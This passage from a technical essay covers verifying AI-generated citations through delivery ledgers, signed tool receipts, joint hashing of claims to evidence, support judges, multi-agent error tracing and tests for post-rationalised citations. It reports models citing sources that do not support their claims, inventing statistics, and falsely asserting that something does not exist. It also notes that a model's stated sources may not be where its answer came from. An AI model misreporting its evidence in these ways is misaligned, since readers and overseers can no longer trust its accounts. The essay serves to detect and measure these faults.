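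If a newspaper hosts a copy of R7 with the same hash, the delivered ranges apply to both copies. A PDF and a web page of the same report will have different hashes and probably different character positions. Software can search both for the quotation, but only the copy the model received counts for this check, and the citation should name that copy.

Two downloads from the same address also need separate entries. If the council revises R7 between them, the harness has to check each quotation against the version it showed the model.

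### Text read by a subagent

Suppose a subagent reads the passage in R7 that records the decision and returns the note "approved: £3.5 million". The main model can use the note, but it has never received the passage. The ledger should list the passage as delivered to the subagent, store the note as a separate artifact and link the two. The check can then return "read by subagent" instead of an ordinary pass.

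Notes are often less reliable than extracts. In Nvidia's AI-Q research system, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from the researcher agent's notes, counting citation mistakes as well as invented content. For extracts, the rate was 3.8%.

When the main agent received extracts instead of notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points, so chance could explain that gain. Citation precision, the share of citations that are appropriate, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

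Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the identifiers of its own notes in the final report. Software could use the link in the ledger to replace such an identifier with the original source.

*The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes the same problem when a model credits a source it knows only through another document. In a small pilot, a reviewer classified 20 of 33 citations as relayed in this way. The credited source fully supported the claim in two of the 15 relayed citations the reviewer checked, compared with six of the 12 direct citations. The project now records who supplied each claim, which source the model credited, how many hops lie between the two, and whether a tool retrieved the credited source.

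### Text later removed from the context

A harness may deliver a passage and clear it before the model writes the sentence. Let *Dᵣ* be the parts of a source that were in the context for request *r*, and let *w* be the request in which the model wrote the sentence. A cited passage *p* is then:

- *in view* if *p* lies within *D_w*;
- *seen earlier* if it lies within some earlier *Dᵣ* but not within *D_w*;
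- *never delivered* if it lies within none of them.

The pseudocode passes the first two cases. A stricter version would treat "seen earlier" as a separate result, so the harness could put the passage back and have the model compare it with the sentence.

### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that signs its records of tool calls. The software that runs a tool creates a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as names and prices. The software then signs the receipt with an HMAC, a hash that combines the data with a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't forge a receipt.

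The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. With its answer, it lists each claim, the type of claim and the receipt it relies on. Basu takes the six types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies sources of knowledge:

| Type of claim | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Direct tool output | The claim matches the receipt's count and facts |
| Inference | The premises appear in the receipt |
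| Comparison | The comparison is valid |
| External source | A tool fetched the source |
| Absence | The tool returned no results |
| Ungrounded | Nothing to check, so the software flags it |

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated cases in four languages, after inserting errors into 1,200 of them. NabaOS detected 94.2% of fabricated tool references, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It was weaker on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and on invented sources (78.4%). It raised false alarms in 4% of the 600 error-free cases and took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

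These figures show how well the system finds the errors Basu inserted. Basu notes that real errors may be subtler or occur in different proportions. The paper reports 91% overall, but the rates above average 87.2%, and the two figures should match because each of the six error types has 200 cases. A simple lookup should also have caught every fabricated reference, since each one names a receipt that doesn't exist.

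Basu says that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts. It covers only the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time. If the code follows that formula, someone who can edit the stored receipts could change a count from three to zero, and a false claim that nothing was found would pass with a valid signature. Signing the whole receipt would fix this.

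The receipts don't record delivered ranges either. A citation to the undelivered decision in R7 would pass the external-source check because a tool fetched R7. A developer could add the ranges to the signed fields.

### Who holds the key

A signature prevents the model from forging a receipt, but whoever holds the key can still forge one. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that Basu's receipts offer no defence if the operator running the agent is compromised. In Figuera's alternative, the service that receives a call signs the receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. An operator can't forge such a receipt without the service's key, though a call the agent never makes still leaves no receipt.

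For R7, the council's web server could sign a statement that it sent the report. It couldn't sign one about the 2,000 characters that the harness then passed on, because it has no record of that step. The company hosting the model receives that text, so its signature on each request would be stronger evidence of delivery. Figuera doesn't propose this use, but it fits the same principle.

A plain log with accurate labels is still useful. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, logs each action on a new line and never changes earlier lines. If the only evidence that a result came from a file is the model's own output, the log labels the link "declared" and never upgrades that label. A ledger could treat citations without a known passage the same way.

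### Binding a claim to its evidence

Software can attach a valid receipt and a valid log to the wrong sentence. Suppose a receipt links "The council approved £3.5 million" to the right passage in R7, and a bug moves the receipt to "The council approved £6 million". The passage still matches its hash and the log is still intact.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by hashing everything together. Leaving out a fixed label at the start, their formula is:

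*D*_joint = SHA-256(*D*_exec ‖ *h_c* ‖ *ρ_c* ‖ *H_R* ‖ *H_m*)

The symbol ‖ means joining the parts end to end. *D*_exec is a hash of the ordered log up to the answer, *h_c* is a hash of the claim, and *ρ_c* gives the claim's position in the answer. *H_R* covers the evidence, including the quotation and its character range, and *H_m* covers details of the run and the source collection. If someone moves the receipt to another sentence, the claim no longer matches it.

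The researchers swapped claims, evidence, runs and document versions between valid receipts, and the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. The shared hash made the most difference when they moved a claim. A citation and a separate log caught 18.0% of those swaps. Adding a common run number raised this to 22.7%, while the joint method caught 99.2%.

This approach can still accept claims that the source doesn't support. In another test, Hu and colleagues damaged 16 valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or reordering events, and the software rejected all 144 damaged versions. They also made 16 receipts whose claims shared words with the source but were not supported by it. The software accepted all 16 because its optional support check measures only word overlap.

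Among 384 claims that people had labelled, 93.8% of the unsupported claims and 99.0% of the supported ones had valid receipts, so checking validity barely helped to tell them apart.

The method assumes that the recording software accurately logs what the harness sends to the model. If it logs all 48,000 characters of R7 when the harness sent only 2,000, every hash will match even though the record of what the model received is wrong.

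### Checking claims about the whole run

A citation check doesn't cover a sentence such as "I read all fourteen reports". Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system called Sauron that checks this kind of claim against the log and the finished files. It uses models as graders but doesn't let them rely on unchecked evidence:

1. An investigating model searches the log and files, then proposes a claim with a *locator*, which says where the evidence is.
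2. Software fetches the material at the locator. It checks exact claims, such as a stored number, mechanically. Other claims go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the fetched material.
3. If the check fails, the system returns the claim with a reason so that the investigator can revise it.
4. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

The researchers compared Sauron with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron's F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the strongest competitor. In a separate test with 637 pairs of altered and clean records, Sauron caught 97% of the inserted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. Access to the full log wasn't enough for a simpler grader to match this, as it caught 84% of the faults and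 raised false alarms on 13% of the clean records.

In a smaller test, removing access to the log lowered Sauron's F1 score by 0.15, while removing claim verification lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the log.

According to Sauron's documentation and the earlier advice on claims of absence, a failed search or a truncated view doesn't prove that something is missing. A harness can enforce this by accepting "R7 does not mention the harbour" only if the ledger shows that the delivered ranges cover the whole report.

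The verifier's input can also be truncated. Sauron keeps only the beginning and end of the material for its separate model call, 12,000 characters in total. If a locator covered the whole of R7, the council's decision would be cut, however those characters were split between the beginning and the end. The locator should therefore be as narrow as possible.

Flynt's GroundEval records which documents an agent searched for and opened, then scores the run against human-reviewed rules, without using a model as a judge. In one case, an agent was asked whether an employee called Jamie had been involved in creating a wiki page on a certain day. The agent answered that no such page existed, without opening the page that proved otherwise. As judges, Kimi-K2.6 rated the response 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 rated it 0.85.

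GroundEval scored the answer 0.000. The paper's abstract presents this as the overall score, but the combined score was 0.191 because the agent received some credit for its search. The comparison was also uneven because the two judge models saw only the question and the response. The example shows why a grader needs the log, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't use one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without any tools on 39 questions about whether something had happened. This result comes from one model and an artificial company, but it suggests that an incomplete search can be worse than none when the question is whether something exists.

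### What a pass leaves open

The first of the three citations passed every check, but the sentence "the council's budget is £6 million" would still be false. The ledger doesn't show whether a passage supports the claim, whether the source is right, or whether unread text contradicts it.

A pass also doesn't mean that the model used the passage. It might have produced the answer from its training and cited R7 because the report was on the same subject. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for measuring how sources influence answers, separates documents that an answer nominally used from those it was sensitive to. Sensitivity can be tested by removing the passage and generating the answer again, but this requires another run. Even then, the answer may stay the same although the model used the passage, because a second source contained the same fact.

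### What to do after a failed check

Removing the citation and keeping the sentence is usually the wrong repair, since the reader then sees the same claim with less sign of trouble. The right repair depends on which check failed:

| Result | What the harness should do first | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | Have the model open the source | Remove the sentence and its citation |
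| Copy missing or changed | Retrieve the source again and have the model reread the passage | Flag that the harness couldn't verify the citation |
| Quotation not found | Replace it with the exact words, or have the model reword the sentence as a paraphrase | Remove the quotation and any claim that depends on it |
| Passage unknown | Ask for a range or quotation from the delivered text | Flag the citation as unverified |
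| Not delivered | Deliver the passage with the text around it and have the model rewrite the sentence | Narrow the claim to what the model did read |

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a harness that lets an agent finish only when it has linked every required claim to evidence in a ledger and software can recalculate the claimed value. If a check fails, the software returns a code giving the reason, and the agent continues working.

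Liu started agents from unfinished tasks that they could still complete. Under an existing controller, 40 of 66 runs ended too early with unsupported answers, while none did under Liu's harness. In 18 of the harness's 66 runs, the agent recovered the missing evidence, and 17 of those runs finished with a supported answer. The harness used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller and cost an extra quarter of a cent.

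An earlier test in the same paper had more striking results but is weaker evidence. Liu's harness accepted none of 288 deliberately faulty results, while the main comparison method accepted 252. The evidence is weaker because the comparison method did no better than accepting a result whenever the agent said it had finished, and because the faults matched the kinds of errors Liu had designed the harness to catch. A model given the full log accepted 56 of the faulty results, but it also rejected half of the 36 sound ones.

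A harness needs a limit on retries, because some sources will never open. It also has to let the model revise its claim. For the undelivered passage in R7, the harness could send characters 31,000 to 33,000 and ask the model to write the sentence again from that text, without showing it the earlier guess. If the passage confirms the £3.5 million, the ledger will contain the range that the citation needs. If the harness can't deliver the passage, the summary should give only the proposal, with the caveat suggested earlier about later sections.

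## Checking that the cited source supports the sentence

The ledger check passes the quotation "a proposed budget of £6 million" even if the model cites it for the sentence "the council's budget is £6 million". A person or another model has to compare the sentence with the source to catch that mistake. When researchers made this comparison for 14 models, nearly all the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 24 to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the researchers divided the text and how much of each source the checker saw.

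### From a summary to a list of judgements

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Pair each claim with its citations.
3. Fetch the text of each cited source, ideally from the harness's stored copy.
4. Ask a *judge*, either a person or a model, whether the text supports the claim.

Each of the first three steps can make a good citation look bad. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited citations in answers to open biomedical questions and found that about 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references. The judge had no claim to assess, so it tended to mark these citations as unsupported. Jeong then extracted the claims again and had them rejudged.

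Pairing sentences with sources is difficult when a paragraph has one citation at the end. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If a paragraph has two sentences of background and a third that cites R7, this rule creates three pairs. If R7 supports only the third sentence, as the writer intended, the paragraph scores one out of three.

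Sentences with several citations cause another problem. "The council approved £3.5 million, and work starts in April" might cite R7 for the money and R11 for the date. A judge that compares the whole sentence with each report separately will reject both citations. Splitting the sentence into two claims, or giving the judge both reports together, avoids this.

### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations support, among the claims that need a citation. Suppose a later summary of the flood reports makes five claims:

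| Claim | Reports cited | Cited reports that support it |
|---|---|---|
| R7 proposed £6 million. | R7 | R7 |
| The council approved £3.5 million. | R7, R3 | R7 |
| The sea wall is 60 years old. | R7, R5 | R7, R5 |
| Work starts in April. | R9 | None |
| The harbour wall is sound. | None | None |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Deleting the citation to R9 would raise precision to 80% without making the summary more reliable, so a checker needs both figures.

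Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare every claim with every listed source, including the sources it doesn't cite. Let *Cᵢⱼ* be 1 if claim *i* cites source *j*, and *Sᵢⱼ* be 1 if source *j* supports claim *i*. Both are otherwise 0. Then:

- citation accuracy = Σ *CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ* / Σ *Cᵢⱼ*
- citation thoroughness = Σ *CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ* / Σ *Sᵢⱼ*

Accuracy is the same as precision. To calculate thoroughness, suppose that R2 and R4 also give the wall's age, R8 repeats the approved amount, and R11 gives the April start date. That makes eight supporting pairs, and the summary cites four of them, so thoroughness is 50%.

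Citing R11 for the start date would fix a real fault. Citing R2 for the wall's age would raise the score just as much, and so would citing R4, even though the officer already has two good sources for the age. Some researchers call a measure like thoroughness "recall", so checking the definition before comparing figures is worthwhile.

### Support in research reports

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Software extracted the citations and tested the links. One model judge then checked whether each page was on the same topic as the claim, and another checked whether the page supported the claim's facts. The second judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't contain it or left the matter uncertain.

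| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
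| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

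For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, yet its sources supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who clicks on its citations and skims the pages will nearly always find something relevant.

Onweller and colleagues describe 130 queries, but the samples may be smaller. Every figure in the second column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and several, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 queries. If each model answered 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from only five reports. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

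### Support falls as agents search more

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

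The share of citations that supported their sentence fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's loss came between two and ten calls, and about nine points came between 10 and 100. The table has no citation counts, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37.2% to 16.7%, is more than noise.

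Onweller and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but the pairing rule could also produce some of the same pattern. If agents that search more also write longer paragraphs with a citation only at the end, the rule will create more pairs that the writer never intended. Scoring only the sentences that have their own citation would show how much this matters.

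Even if the fall is real, it isn't a reason to avoid opening pages. A search budget of 150 calls adds sources, but the model may still read only a little of each.

### Other counts of unsupported citations

Venkit and colleagues sent 303 questions to nine public search and research products in August 2025. GPT-5 served as the judge and made about 80,000 comparisons. These are the results for the research products and GPT-5's ordinary search:

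| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

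GPT-5's research mode did far better than its ordinary search, so extra steps don't always harm citations. The other figures need care because the ICLR 2026 abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives an accuracy range of 40 to 80%, although GPT-5 search falls below it. The text of the 2025 version also puts Gemini at 40.3% instead of 50.3%.

Perplexity's row is also hard to interpret. Its average answer had about six citations, and three or four of them were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

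Jeong's audit found a much lower failure rate in biomedicine. Three open-weight models produced 4,863 citations, and 0.7% of the identifiers matched no record. Among the citations that did match a record, 15.9% did not support the claim when judged by GLM-5.1, and 10.6% when judged by Claude Opus 4.7.

In one of Jeong's examples, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The model named the right trial and gave a roughly correct efficacy figure, so only the identifier was wrong.

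Jeong's lower failure rate depends partly on having a separate category for partial support. GLM-5.1 classified 37.4% of the papers as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Counting partial support as failure would raise the rate from 16% to 63%. That is probably too harsh, but when Jeong applied a stricter yes-or-no test to 25 of the partial verdicts, 10 became failures.

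LLM-written reference answers also had unreliable citations. Jeong generated these "gold" answers to help write the marking criteria. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claim. A developer who scores a summary by comparing its citations with those in such an answer may therefore penalise the summary for choosing a better source.

### News answers

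The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a study in which journalists judged AI assistants' answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.

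In its press release, EBU (2025) adds that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems and that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC test. A companion toolkit from BBC/EBU includes an error that is easy to miss in news, which is crediting syndicated material to the wrong outlet. A newspaper may print an agency's story word for word, so the page supports the sentence even though the summary credits the newspaper instead of the agency.

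These rates are per answer, so they can't be compared with rates per citation. If 5% of a system's citations are bad and errors are independent, about 40% of its answers with ten citations will contain at least one bad citation (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

| Study | What it counts | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of claims and citations | Web page, with no limit stated for the factual judge | 24–77% supported |
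| Venkit and colleagues | Citations | Extracted text of the full page | 31–79% accurate for the products above |
| Jeong | Citations that lead to a record | Title and abstract | 11–16% unsupported |
| EBU | Whole answers | Journalists' assessment | 31% with serious sourcing problems |

### How much of the source the judge sees

A judge that sees only the start of a source can make the same mistake as the model it is checking. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters for the judge that assessed the page's topic. They give no limit for the factual judge, but their pseudocode passes the same stored page to both, so the factual judge may have read the whole page or only the same 5,000 characters.

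The difference matters because the factual judge failed any claim it couldn't find in the page text. If it was given only the opening of each page, the support rates are too low, especially for claims based on details further down. The missing text could also have exaggerated how much support rates fell as agents searched more, if agents that searched more cited more of those details.

The effect is easy to see with R7, where the council's decision comes long after the preview ends:

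| Sentence citing R7 | True? | Judge with the preview | Judge with all of R7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "R7 opens with a proposal for £6 million." | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| "The only budget figure in R7 is £6 million." | No | Likely to pass it | Contradicted |
| "The council approved £3.5 million." | Yes | Not found | Supported |

The judge's verdict on the second sentence is reasonable given the text it received. A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily do better, unless it detected that text was missing and requested it. Raising the limit to 5,000 or even 20,000 characters wouldn't change any of the three verdicts.

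The third sentence shows how a partial view can make a careful summary look worse than a careless one. A model that read all of R7 and cited the decision would fail, while one that read only the preview and reported the proposal would pass. Training a model on those verdicts would teach it to cite the beginnings of documents.

Jeong's judges saw only titles and abstracts, which may explain some of the partial verdicts, because details of a method or subgroup are often only in the full paper. A check of 149 citations against full texts gave a failure rate of 16.1%, close to the rate from abstracts, which suggests that the overall rate isn't due only to the missing text. Individual verdicts could still be wrong, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

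The safest method for R7 is to give the judge the full report. That costs about 12 cents, as calculated earlier, and one request can check every sentence that cites the report. If a source is too long to supply in full, the harness can supply the cited passage with the text around it, then search the rest of the source for other passages on the same subject.

The judge also needs a way to distinguish text that contradicts the sentence from text that doesn't address it. It could answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not found in the text shown". If the harness records which characters the judge saw, it can show more text after each "not found" answer until the judge has seen the whole source.

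Even a judge with the full source checks the sentence only against that source. In the PayPal case described by Walters and colleagues, the model cited an outdated company page for its claim about the chief executive, and a judge who read the page would probably approve the citation.

### How reliable the judge is

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Venkit and colleagues had people make 100 of the support judgements and found a correlation of 0.62 between the human judgements and GPT-5's, which they call moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues manually reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts to calibrate their factual judge but don't report an agreement rate.

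Jeong reports *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two model judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7, was 0.755. A person without medical expertise then checked 50 citations, and their kappa was only 0.29 with GLM-5.1 and 0.51 with Opus 4.7. The person rejected six citations, GLM-5.1 rejected 18, and Opus 4.7 rejected 11.

The models may have been too strict, or the person may have accepted papers that were only on the right topic. Jeong can't tell which without medical experts. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement on ordinary citations is probably higher, though two models that agree may share a bias.

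A judge's errors matter most when the summaries are good. Suppose 90 of 100 citations are sound, and the judge rejects 10% of the sound ones and accepts 20% of the bad ones. It will reject nine sound citations and eight bad ones, so more than half of its rejections will be mistakes. If only 50 citations are sound, it will reject five of those and 40 bad ones, so most of its rejections will be right.

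Walters and colleagues dealt with this by letting a model approve a citation only if it supplied an exact quotation from the page. A person had to make or confirm every negative verdict that required judgement. This review takes people little time when failures are rare. If nobody will review the summary, the harness could send each rejected sentence back to the writing model with the judge's reason and the relevant passage.

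### Errors passed between agents

A support check on the finished summary shows that a sentence is wrong but not which step introduced the error. Suppose one agent extracts the council's decision from R7, a second writes the note "budget reduced to £3.5 million", and a coordinating agent writes "the council reduced the budget by £3.5 million". The extract and the note are correct, and the coordinator introduced the error by changing "to" to "by".

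Hirsch and colleagues trace such errors backwards. They first compare the final sentence with the material the coordinator received. If the two don't match, or the coordinator dropped or misused a citation, they assign the error to the coordinator. Otherwise, they repeat the test on the agent that wrote the material, and keep moving back until they find a mistake or reach the original page.

They distinguish four kinds of mistake in written text:

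- the agent's input does not support the sentence;
- the sentence relies on input that had no citation;
- the agent had a cited source but left out the citation;
- the agent cited some of the sources it needed but not all of them.

The judge matched the agreed human label for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The human annotators agreed with each other at 0.71 before a third person resolved their disagreements.

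The most reliable agents handled one document at a time. MS-Agent's single-document summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, and TrajectoryKit's, written by a weaker model, had mistakes in 14.9%. When an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the documents from a search together, the rate was 62.0%. The systems and models differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents, but it supports keeping a separate summary or extract for each source.

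In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the coordinator, though it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences. The agent that wrote research notes made mistakes far more often, as reported earlier, but accounted for only 14.8% of the final errors. Many of its notes never reached the final reports, which the coordinator wrote.

The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the coordinator, because it works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the note contains a false figure and the coordinator then drops the figure's citation, the method attributes the error to the coordinator and doesn't count the false figure. The 84.7% therefore measures where the last mistake occurred. Fixing the coordinator could expose some earlier errors that its mistakes had hidden.

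About 30% of the coordinator's errors in AI-Q were unsupported content and the rest concerned citations, so the two fixes the researchers tried were sensible. The first gave the coordinator source extracts instead of notes and produced the modest gains reported earlier. The second was a single instruction not to use information without a citation. It raised recall by about five points, almost exactly as much as the extracts did, and precision by about three. These gains, too, could be due to chance.

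Such an instruction would probably help TrajectoryKit less. About 95% of the errors in its final reports were unsupported content, often precise statistics that the cited source didn't contain. Its citation recall was 7.1%, versus 58.7% for AI-Q on the same 20 questions.

### Supporting an answer and producing it

A source can support a sentence even if the model never used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as *correct* if the source supports the statement, and as *faithful* if the model also retrieved that source and it had a causal effect on the statement.

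Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another only praises its nightlife. If the model produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched, which they call *post-rationalisation*, a citation to the first document is correct but not faithful, and a citation to the second is neither. A support judge can detect that the nightlife citation is wrong but can't determine how the model arrived at the other one.

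To test for this, they took phrases of two to four tokens that Command R+, a 2024 model, had cited in its answers. They added each phrase to a different document and ran the question again. When the old statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

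Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that the last figure needs a comparison without the added words, because a model will probably cite a document again if it already cites it elsewhere in its answer. In their own version of the test, the model cited the planted documents in 79 to 90% of cases with the added words and in 100% without them. The high figure came from how they selected the documents.

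The test with previously uncited documents doesn't have this problem, as long as it counts only citations for the original claim. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 2.9% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia result as about one in seven, though the rate for one set was closer to one in eleven.

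These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Khan and Bhuyan included runs in which the old statement didn't reappear. Including such runs in the earlier study would lower its 57% to between 36% and 40%. The two studies also used different models, questions and planted phrases.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the original article was still available.

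Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have just followed instructions, since the prompt told it to use only the supplied passages and the added words were in the cartoon passage. They haven't checked the cases by hand to see how often this applies. The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

Training for correct answers did not reduce the behaviour. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. Two showed no clear change, and the third was three points worse on one of four question sets. The study could have missed an improvement of a few points, but probably not one of seven or more. The agents also worked from fixed passages instead of searching. The result makes sense because the rewards never depended on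 the citations.

A more direct test is to change the source. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a model relies on a document, altering the relevant information should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses. A developer could replace £3.5 million with £3.9 million in a test copy of R7 and run the summary again. If the model still writes £3.5 million and cites R7, it didn't take the figure from that report. The developer has to leave R8 out of this test because it also contains the approved amount.

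If a passage supports the £3.5 million figure, the officer can justify using it. The developer has more reason to run the second test, because a model that answers from memory may repeat the figure after the council has changed it.
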